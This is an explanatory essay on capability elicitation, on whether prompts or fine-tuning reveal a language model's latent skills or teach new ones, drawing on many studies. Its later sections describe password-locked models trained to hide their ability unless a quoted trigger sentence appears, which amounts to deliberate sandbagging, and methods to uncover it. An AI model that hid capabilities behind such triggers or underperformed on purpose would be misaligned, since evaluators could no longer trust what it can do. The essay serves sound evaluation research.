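If almost any network can do almost anything with the right input, we learn little about a particular model by finding an input that works. Two further views address this by adding a condition. One concerns whether the model would succeed if it tried, and the other concerns what it would cost someone to make it succeed.

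Philosophers since the early twentieth century have explained human abilities in terms of what a person would do if they tried. A sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would play if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI, proposing that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this view, a model can have a capability it doesn't show, and right answers it reached by doing something other than the task don't count towards having the capability.

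### The parts of an evaluation

Harding and Sharadin explain their terms with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase the testers show him is a query, and the success condition for that query is that his verdict matches what the testers already know. The choice of vases and of how to mark his answers is an operationalisation construct, a way of turning a general ability into queries with success conditions. The background conditions are the rest of the situation, such as the lighting and how long he may look.

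If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers, and the success condition is that the output equals their sum. The prompt is a background condition that turns the query into input the model can process. The same query can be written as "What is 23 + 34?" or in many other forms.

Testers also have to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They count the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the sampling procedure, the prompt and any content filter as background conditions, because researchers vary these between tests and still consider it the same model. In general, they treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every evaluation.

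The paper admits that this is largely a convention, and it makes an exception for complex programs that chain many model calls together, which it would count as new models. By this convention, the settings that preserved GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 look like background conditions, while a harness with an elaborate built-in strategy may be part of a new model. The paper doesn't say how complex a program must be to count as a new model.

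### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning researchers use a simpler definition, on which a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions. But reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the vases, or he might be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. They give the real example of BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another. It did so largely through shortcuts such as counting shared words, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

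Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model M can do a task φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this holds reliably across queries:

If being directed at φ is the best explanation of M's output, then M succeeds at φ.

"Trying" is their shorthand for the first half of that sentence, and it implies no will or intention. For language models they offer a behavioural test. An output y counts as directed at φ if and only if two things are true:

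- The model is sensitive to changes in the input that are relevant to φ, so it produces a different output when a tester makes them.
- The model is insensitive to changes that are irrelevant to φ, so it still produces y.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the model still gives the right answer, but changing 23 to 24 makes no difference, so it isn't adding. The tester has to change only the question, because if the prompt were also updated with the new correct answer each time, the model could pass by copying it. A wrong answer can also count as trying, because the test measures only how the output responds to changes.

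One change of each kind is not enough, because a model that guesses among four options would pass both checks 19% of the time (3/4 × 1/4). With three changes of each kind, it would pass all the checks 0.7% of the time.

Testers give the model many queries under several sets of background conditions and discard the outputs that fail the test of trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under even one set of conditions, it has the capability. Conditions count only if the model tries under them, so a prompt that gives it the answer to repeat doesn't count. For a claim about a model in a particular product, testers also hold fixed whatever the user can't change. A product with a perfect content filter would therefore lack a harmful ability that the model inside it still had.

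### One prompted success and one fine-tuned success

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly improved GPT-3's score on arithmetic word problems. To apply the analysis to this gain, a tester would change a number in each problem and check that the answer changed, then change the characters' names and check that the answer stayed the same. Kojima and colleagues did not run these checks. If the model passed them, the prompt would count as a condition in which it tries, and its success there would mean that it already had the capability. Its low score without the prompt would not count against this, since one suitable set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin hold that step-by-step prompting does not change whether the model tries, but raises its chance of success when it does. Solved examples, by contrast, can get a model to try the intended task instead of a different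 one.

The verdict is different for the language model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to play chess. If its moves change when a piece moves to another square but not when the tester rephrases the request, the fine-tuned model can play chess as well as its rating suggests. But fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the core function, so Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a second model. Its success is therefore not direct evidence of what the original model can do.

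Fine-tuning can provide indirect evidence that the original model already had an ability. If the fine-tuning needs very little computation compared with the original training, the model probably had the ability, and the amount of computation might measure how hard the ability is to elicit. How well this inference works depends on what the fine-tuning examples contain, and only experiments on fine-tuning can test it.

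### Competence and performance

The conditional analysis builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the distinction with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Because infants have poor motor control, psychologists instead measure how long they look at objects in a puppet show. Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised them.

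Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Sign language removed that obstacle for a chimpanzee named Nim, and he still failed to learn its grammar. Firestone finds a similar case in nine image networks that could learn to tell whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance on whether they were the same. The same-or-different task had only two possible answers, so a restricted choice of labels could not explain the failure.

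Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Image networks tend to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers trained them on pictures in which only shape identified the object, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that they could have done so before but had never needed to. The result supports this conclusion if it is about what this kind of network can learn. But it can't show that the networks already had the ability, because the new training may have created it.

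Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, avoid this problem by comparing ways of testing the same weights. They studied 13 base models (language models that have only been pretrained), with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They tested each model in two ways, by asking it which sentence was more grammatical and by checking which sentence it gave a higher probability. The second method generally produced better scores. Models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, did little better than chance when asked, so someone who only asked would have concluded that they had not learned the grammar.

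The gap between the harder and easier methods shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for grammar (though only just), word prediction and digit puzzles, but not for trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. In several tests, though, Pythia's gaps hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training and found that abilities showed up earlier with the easier methods.

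Part of the gap on the digit puzzles may come from guessing. The easier method offered a fixed set of answers, so a model with no ability would sometimes pick the right one by chance but would almost never write the right digits. The grammar results don't have this weakness, since guessing gives 50% with either method.

A newer approach supplies part of the task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares two probabilities for each step X of a task:

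Natural capability = P(success at X | no help with earlier steps)

Intrinsic capability = P(success at X | correct results for earlier steps supplied)

A model with high intrinsic but low natural capability can do the step but usually goes wrong before reaching it. Its high intrinsic capability is evidence of a latent ability for that step alone, because the tester has done the earlier steps.

Failures can also come from a model's habits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that models with similar capabilities but different tendencies, such as different levels of risk aversion, differ predictably in performance. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), AI agents trying to exploit software vulnerabilities sometimes completed a step after writing in their notes that it was impossible. A tester who ended the run when the agent wrote that note would have wrongly concluded that it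 could not complete the step.

### Objections to the conditional analysis

The word "trying" is easy to object to. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* starts from a distinction between the dispositions of objects, such as fragility, and the abilities of agents, and it is unclear which of these a language model has. Harding and Sharadin answer that their test works either way and that it doesn't matter what the capacity is called. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) avoids the issue by defining capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. Capability in this sense is easier to measure, but the definition gives up the distinction between competence and performance, so GPT-6 Astra, which has two ARC-AGI-3 scores from two harnesses, would have two different capabilities.

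"Reliably" is also vague, and Harding and Sharadin set no threshold for it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary model that passes 60% of its attempts at ten tasks. The model might solve six tasks every time and the other four never, or it might solve nine tasks some of the time but none every time. In the second case it can do more tasks, but none dependably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the chance of success to exceed a stated minimum, which at least makes the choice of threshold explicit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* averages performance over many similar prompts. A model that succeeds with only one prompt in a hundred would probably lack the capability by that standard, but could have it on the conditional analysis.

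In practice, the test can also lead a tester to mistake inability for not trying. Suppose a model that can't multiply writes digits that change whenever someone rewords the question. Every output fails the second check, so the tester discards them all and has no failures left to count. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a few queries, and they suggest looking at its internal states instead. Their advice prevents a false claim of ability, but the tester still doesn't know whether the ability is absent.

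The analysis's biggest weakness for telling latent capabilities from created ones is that it rules out prompts that supply the answer but not prompts that supply the method, such as the multiplication tutorial. With the tutorial in its prompt, the model's answer changes with the numbers and stays the same when the tester rewords the question. The model therefore counts as trying and succeeding, and so as able to multiply, even though the method came from the prompt. If someone instead trains the model on the same tutorial, only the fine-tuned model counts as able to multiply, not the original.

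A defender could fairly reply that the analysis is about what a model can do, wherever the ability came from. The core function does turn the tutorial and the numbers into the right product. But then a model can have a capability in this sense without that capability being latent.

A well-known objection concerns agents who cannot try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model even to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that the training removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this last claim has a definite truth value, and they borrow a fix from work on human ability. Under the revised view, a model has an ability only if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would typically produce the result. For a language model, they measure availability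 by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action.

Philosophers still dispute whether the repair works for people. When applied to models, it makes ability a matter of degree. An action with a probability of one in a million is available only to someone who can draw about a million samples.

### What it costs to reach a capability

An evaluator who worries about misuse can go further and treat cost as the main consideration. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a user can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it on its own. The paper leaves such claims about users for later work, but these claims matter most for misuse.

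On this view, the harm someone can do depends on the money, skill and data they need to get the result. Once those are fixed, it makes no difference where the capability came from. A company policy that testers should match their effort to the resources of likely misusers follows the same logic. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within set limits on work and input. It calls a change to the input "assistance" if the change lowers the work needed. A hint can do that by prompting the model to use a method it has already learned or by supplying a new one.

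The comparison also has to include what the person could do without the model. Here are four cases with invented costs for someone who has $1,000 to spend on a dangerous task:

| Origin of the capability | Cost with the model | Cost without it | Does the model put the task within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | $200 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Created with a public dataset | $200 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Latent, but the prompt is very hard to find | $2 million | $50,000 | No |
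| Latent | $200 | $150 | No, it already was |

The first two models are equally dangerous when this person uses them, even though their capabilities have different origins. The third has a latent capability that the person can't use, at least until someone publishes the prompt. Training also requires skill and access to the data, which $1,000 may not buy.

Stating the cost also makes a safety claim more precise. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how evaluators usually argue that a model is unable to do something. They estimate the probability that it can solve each of a set of tasks and combine the estimates. On the cost view, evaluators should also state the resources assumed in each estimate. The same paper warns that a highly autonomous system might gain tools or access that its deployer didn't intend, so a limit based on the user's resources may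 not hold for it.

The cost view can therefore determine whether a model is dangerous when particular people use it, as long as the evaluator has found the lowest-cost method available to them. How hard evaluators must look for that method is a separate problem. A scientist cannot infer what training produced from even a correct cost estimate, because the first two models in the table cost the same to use, although only one had learned the skill before elicitation.

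A capability's origin also helps predict whether it will stay hard to obtain. For example, a dangerous task may depend on know-how that only a few laboratories have. If the model lacks that know-how, a person has to get it elsewhere, so keeping it secret still offers some protection. But if the model learned it in training, one published prompt could make it available to everyone.

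## Whether a change of prompt reveals a skill or adds one

Some changes to a prompt, such as replacing a colon with a dash or "Answer" with "ANSWER", give the model no new facts or methods. If such a change raises the score by more than chance would explain, the model already had what it needed to get the extra questions right.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a prompt's format affects a model's score. They wrote rules that generate equivalent formats by varying capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options. On each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they tried ten random formats while keeping the instructions and solved examples the same. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. On several tasks it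 was over 70 points, and it reached 76 for a version of Meta's Llama 2. They counted the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so badly formed answers can't explain the low scores.

Larger models were also sensitive to format, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. In a comparison of the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, when one model led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least that much in a different format 14% of the time.

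Those models are now old, and two measurements on newer ones found much smaller effects. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems, then reworded each problem without changing its logic. GPT-5.5 solved both wordings of a problem almost as often as it solved the original wording alone, with a difference of only 0.76%. This test is stricter than comparing average scores, because a model that scored 80% on each wording would solve both only 64% of the time if the results were independent. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash also had similar average scores on the two wordings, but they solved only one of the two more often than GPT-5.5 did. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested calculations about electricity grids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the true value in 37% to 38% of cases with each of four prompt formats.

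Both measurements cover technical problems, so newer models may still be sensitive to prompt format on other kinds of problems. But for a recent model, a large rise in score probably comes more from the prompt's content than from its format.

### Solved examples

Many prompts contain a few solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell argued that these mainly help a model locate a task it already knows. One way to test this is to give the examples wrong answers. Suppose a prompt shows 16 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, then asks the model to judge a new one. If the model is learning how to judge reviews from the labels, random labels should ruin its performance.

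Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on six language models, the largest being GPT-3, with up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and the models still generally scored higher with randomly labelled examples than with none. Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Showing the allowed labels often helped too, as did presenting each example as a text followed by a label. The examples seem to have indicated the kind of task, which the models then did with what they had learned in pretraining.

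There are some exceptions to the averages. One model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences. Min and colleagues also cite later work in which reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, lowered scores substantially. Reversed labels follow a consistent but wrong rule, so a model that scores lower with them is making some use of how texts and labels are paired.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two ways a model can use examples. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from them. They measured recognition with random labels, as Min and colleagues had. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" with numbers. They reassigned the numbers for each prompt, so the model could learn what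 a number meant only from the examples.

When the examples in the prompt had random labels, scores were above chance but hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat guessing by about 10 points. When numbers replaced the usual label words, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 32 examples, the largest models did better with correctly paired numbers than with randomly assigned words. A prompt that helps a small model recognize a task it already knows can therefore teach a large model a rule.

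The rule that the large models learned was modest, though. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn which number stands for praise, which takes one bit by the information criterion. Pan and colleagues accept that the models may have been matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. Scores with numbered labels rose less with model size on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, so the balance between them may differ between two versions of one model.

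### A language from a grammar book

A better test of teaching uses a task that the model can't have encountered in training. Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with virtually no web presence, according to *Cartridges* (2025). Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether a model can translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They reported that models could learn to translate from the book. This looks like a clear case of a prompt creating a capability.

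Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* which part of the book was responsible. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters and words matched a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
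|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples accounted for most of the improvement, although they make up less than a fifth of the book's text. The explanations alone also scored higher than an empty prompt, and the whole book scored slightly higher than the examples in one translation direction. Aycock and colleagues attribute these differences to vocabulary, because the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) notes that Tanzer and colleagues' experiments had also pointed to the translated sentences as the main source of the improvement.

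Aycock and colleagues then trained a small translation model on the book's sentences. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 translating into English. A very different model acquired a similar skill from the same material, which is good evidence that the material gave Gemini its skill. The two sides dispute which part of the prompt gave Gemini the skill, but neither claims that Gemini could translate Kalamang beforehand.

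Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, found that a model can learn from explanations in its prompt, within narrow limits. They invented languages by enciphering French and Latin, with a new cipher for each test item, so that no model could have seen the words before. They asked GPT-4o-mini to translate English into these languages. On the simplest task, forming plural nouns, it got 0% right with a word list and 11% when the prompt also contained translated examples. With the relevant pages of grammar, which included those examples, it got 41%, and 66% if it reasoned step by step. On sentences that combined several rules, it scored close to 0% with any of these prompts.

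The two results are compatible because GPT-4o-mini received only the passages it needed, while Gemini had to find them in a whole book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites evidence that finding the right rule is a bottleneck.

Reference material in a prompt can also seem to teach a model something when it only helps the model recall what it already knows. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, showed models sentences in an unnamed language beside their English translations. They then asked about the grammar, for example whether numbers come before or after nouns. With 128 sentence pairs, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored about 6 points higher than when they had only the language's name. Shuffling the translations so that none matched its sentence made almost no difference to the scores. The models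 had recognised many of the languages and were answering from memory. From 16 pairs, the three models in the study could name between 59% and 80% of the 195 languages.

When the researchers disguised the languages with a cipher, the models could name almost none of them, and shuffling the translations now lowered the scores of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 by 5 or 6 points. Even then, the models often answered as if the unknown language worked like the language of the translations. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 wrongly classed 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% without translations.

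The models' explanations showed only part of this. On undisguised languages written in the Latin alphabet, Gemma 4 named a specific language in 36% to 40% of its answers and Qwen3.6 in 57% to 63%, usually correctly. But 80% to 94% of the three models' answers quoted sentences from the prompt, even when the translations were mismatched. Qwen3.6 pointed out the mismatch in a third of its answers, and the other two models rarely did. A model that cites the prompt as its source may still have got the answer from memory.

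A successful Kalamang translation therefore involves both a created capability and a latent one. The prompt supplied the words and rules of Kalamang, but the model could already use reference material. Training can improve this latent ability. In Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), training a small model to translate other languages from reference material raised its score on five languages it had not trained on from 0.18 to 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match.

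### Picking the best of many prompts

A prompt that neither teaches nor reminds can still appear to work if an experimenter tries enough of them. Suppose a model's true score on some kind of question is 20%, and the experimenter tries 50 prompts that change nothing on a test of 100 questions. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4 points:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

The highest of 50 independent scores is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, so the best prompt will score about 29%:

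20 + 2.25 × 4 = 29

The inflation grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions. These are the average best scores when the true score is always 20%:

| Prompts tried | Test of 100 questions | Test of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% |
| 500 | 33% | 24% |

An ordinary significance test on the winning prompt alone won't reveal the problem. The chance of scoring 29 or more by luck is 2% with one prompt but 64% with 50. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because a model tends to get the same questions right whatever the prompt, so the scores aren't independent.

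Testing the winning prompt on fresh questions removes the effect, because its luck on the first 100 doesn't carry over. On 100 fresh questions its expected score is 20% again, and it will usually score between 12% and 28%. A prompt that really raises the score to 29% should still average 29%. With 400 fresh questions the standard deviation falls to 2 points, which is enough to tell the two prompts apart. The experimenter must test only the winner on the fresh set, because trying all 50 prompts there and reporting the best would bring the problem back.

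*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* reports that the prompt format that worked best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 test cases had an average error of 0.700 on 100 fresh ones, while another format had an error of 0.402. The fresh cases may have been harder, and the benchmark ran each only once, so luck may not be the whole explanation. Still, anyone who had chosen a format after the first 50 cases would have recommended one that did worse on the fresh cases.

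The same arithmetic applies to the gaps between prompt formats that Sclar and colleagues measured. If a model got a random half of 1,000 questions right in each of ten formats, its best and worst scores would differ by about 5 points. Luck may therefore explain much of the median gap of 7.5 points, though it can't explain gaps of 70.

### What a direct request can show

The simplest change of prompt is to ask for something outright. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompts described a difficulty, such as a looming deadline or a quarrel, and left the model free to resolve it. Shigemura looked for solutions without a causal explanation, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence, and found none. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave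 them in 80% to 87% of 90 trials.

A tester who saw only the study's first 300 outputs might have concluded that the models couldn't produce this kind of content, but one plain request would have shown that they could. Zero cases in 300 means only that the rate under those prompts is probably below about 1.2%.

The direct requests show less about what the models could do beforehand. One of the two prompts asked for examples "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model could have given a passable answer by expanding on the prompt. Listing such endings is also a different task from writing a story that uses one. Nobody doubts that these models can write about miracles, but this method would provide only weak evidence of a skill that was in doubt. If a tester asks for a dangerous procedure and names its main steps, the model may take much of a correct answer from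 the question.

Shigemura acknowledges several limits. One person classified all the outputs, and counted ambiguous cases as ordinary solutions. The models ran through public web interfaces, so nobody can repeat the test on the same versions. No prompt told the models that supernatural elements were welcome. Shigemura also planned and counted the direct requests after the main study, and warns against treating the results as a general measure of capability. Shigemura suggests that post-training suppresses these solutions, but didn't test any base models, so the models may simply assign a higher probability to ordinary endings.

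### Controls for a prompt that works

Suppose a model scores 20% with a plain prompt and 60% with a longer one that contains solved examples. The longer prompt may have reminded the model of a task it knew or taught it a new method. If the rise had been to 29%, the winning prompt might merely have been lucky. Each possibility predicts different results when the experimenter changes one thing at a time, as these invented scores show:

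| Test | Reminder | New method | Lucky prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning prompt, on the questions used to choose it | 60% | 60% | 29% |
| Winning prompt, fresh questions | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Winning prompt, reworded | 58% | 58% | 20% |
| Filler text of the same length | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Same examples with scrambled answers | 57% | 22% | 20% |
| Winning prompt, control model | 22% | 55% | 20% |

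Testing a prompt on new questions and in different wordings can show whether it worked by luck, but not whether it revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Rewording is still useful because a prompt that works in only one exact form is suspicious. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyses 132,000 variations, prompts with higher average scores were also more stable when their style changed. The rewording must keep the content the same. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares versions of a prompt that include a reordered instruction, three solved examples and a request to think step by step. Only the reordered instruction is a paraphrase, since the solved examples add new material and the step-by-step request gives the model more room to reason before it answers.

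A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so experimenters can test whether the content matters by replacing it with filler text of the same length. If the filler works as well as the real prompt, the model did not learn the skill from the prompt's content. Filler alone is a poor control for prompts like "Let's think step by step", which work by making the answer longer, so experimenters also need to compare answers of similar length.

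Scrambling the answers in the examples is a better test of whether a prompt reminds the model of a skill or teaches it one, because it removes the method but keeps the topic, vocabulary and layout. Random labels did this for the film reviews, and mismatched translations did it for the unnamed languages. If the score barely changes, it came mostly from what the model already knew. A large drop is harder to interpret, since wrong examples can also mislead a model that knows the task.

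Testing the same prompt on a control model shows how much the prompt can teach. Without a control, a tester looking for sandbagging could mistake an ordinary gain for a sign of it. In a UK auditing game, some prompts raised the scores of benign models. The control must lack the skill but learn from prompts as well as the tested model does. This makes a smaller model a bad choice, since Pan and colleagues found that small models learned little from examples that taught larger ones a new rule. A small control could fail even when the prompt taught the larger model the task, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the larger model already knew it.

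## Whether fine-tuning unlocks a skill or teaches it

Fine-tuning examples usually contain right answers, so they could teach a model the skill that a tester is looking for. Testers who use fine-tuning to bring out a hidden skill rely on an inference that Harding and Sharadin describe: success after very little training suggests that the model already had the skill.

### Why a few examples look like unlocking

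Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. They imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and that Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time. The higher the probability that the model gives to an answer, the fewer bits Alice needs to send it. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so later answers usually take fewer bits. The measure, called excess description length (EDL), adds up the extra bits that each answer took compared with a new answer after training:

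EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits for answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average number for unseen answers after training. Memorising answers doesn't add to the total. If the training answers are random, the model gets no better at predicting new ones, and the expected EDL is zero.

Suppose two models start at 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The other improves evenly, averaging 1.75 bits per answer, so its EDL is 1,250 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model took 500 times as much information from the examples.

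*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. It reports that if a model already has a capability, a few bits from a single example can unlock much of its best performance, while teaching a model the capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge before training.

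Limiting how many weights can change also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

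A training example, like a solved example in a prompt, may only need to show the model which task to perform. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" If a model can produce all three, one example is enough to show it which kind the tester wants.

A skill that a model shows after seeing only a little data may still be new to it. A short example can contain a new method, as the hint about the colours of the missing squares does for the domino problem. A model also needs less teaching if it already has related skills. One that can add and multiply single digits has little left to learn about long multiplication, even if it has never done any. Li and Liu warn that good demonstrations may pass on behaviour that a model would not have produced on its own.

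If the tester scores the whole response, a model's score will improve quickly once it learns to begin with "The answer is", even if it gets no better at the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. They also show that EDL depends on the training procedure, so two models' EDLs are comparable only if the tester trained both the same way.

The way the total grows may also help show whether fine-tuning taught a skill or unlocked it. In one of their simplified examples, a model can't do a task reliably until it has seen all of the task's separate parts. If there are 50 parts and each training example covers one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average. Each new example adds more useful information as the model approaches that point, and less afterwards. A model that already knew the parts would gain most from its first examples. Real skills rarely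 divide so neatly, so researchers need to check this inference on models whose hidden abilities they know.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts for weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn the exact sentence.

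The researchers know that the ability is there because the password brings it out and contains nothing that would help with the task.

They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without using the password, and tested them on other problems. GPT-4 wrote the solutions for code and mathematics.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Demonstrations that restored most of the hidden performance |
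|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Few, but the score stayed below the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice task needed more examples because each answer is short. A letter from A to D carries at most 2 bits of information, while a full solution shows the model how to respond at every step.

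The demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the models to program. The researchers produced the weak answers for code and mathematics by training a small model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems (about 380 for code and 1,250 for mathematics). Pythia-1B still performed poorly after this training. This comparison is only a rough control, because a model with 1 billion parameters may learn more slowly than one with 7 billion.

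Better evidence comes from training on one kind of problem and testing on another. Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others. When the researchers locked a single model on both code and mathematics, training it on either one raised its score on the other. The improvement usually carried over even when each kind of problem had its own password, although results on multiple-choice questions varied by subject. A model can't learn much about writing programs from solutions to mathematics problems, so the training must have undone something that was holding back both skills.

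### When recovery failed

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their performance with the password. Adding more of these examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version couldn't do a dangerous task well, its demonstrations might not have brought out any greater ability in the later one.

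Training on correct demonstrations can fail to recover a model's full performance. On the program-critique task, the locked model wrote better critiques with the password than after training on the reference critiques. Training it on the strong model's own critiques instead brought it very close to its full performance. The reference critiques were probably hard for the model to imitate.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where a tester has no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right. In the simplest, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, repeating this 50 times. This method and a related one that trains on pairs of better and worse answers recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques.

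Both methods depend on the locked model sometimes giving a right answer. On mathematics, models that had learned to imitate Pythia-1B almost never gave one, and the results were much worse. Models trained to write random tokens when the password was missing did not recover. If a model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 has only a 6% chance of containing a right answer, so there is usually nothing to reward. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations helped by giving the model a better starting point.

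The locks might also have been unusually shallow, since the researchers added them by fine-tuning models that were already capable. To check this, they trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. They locked some models with a password from the start of training and others only after the models had learned the functions. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

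### How far locked models resemble natural ones

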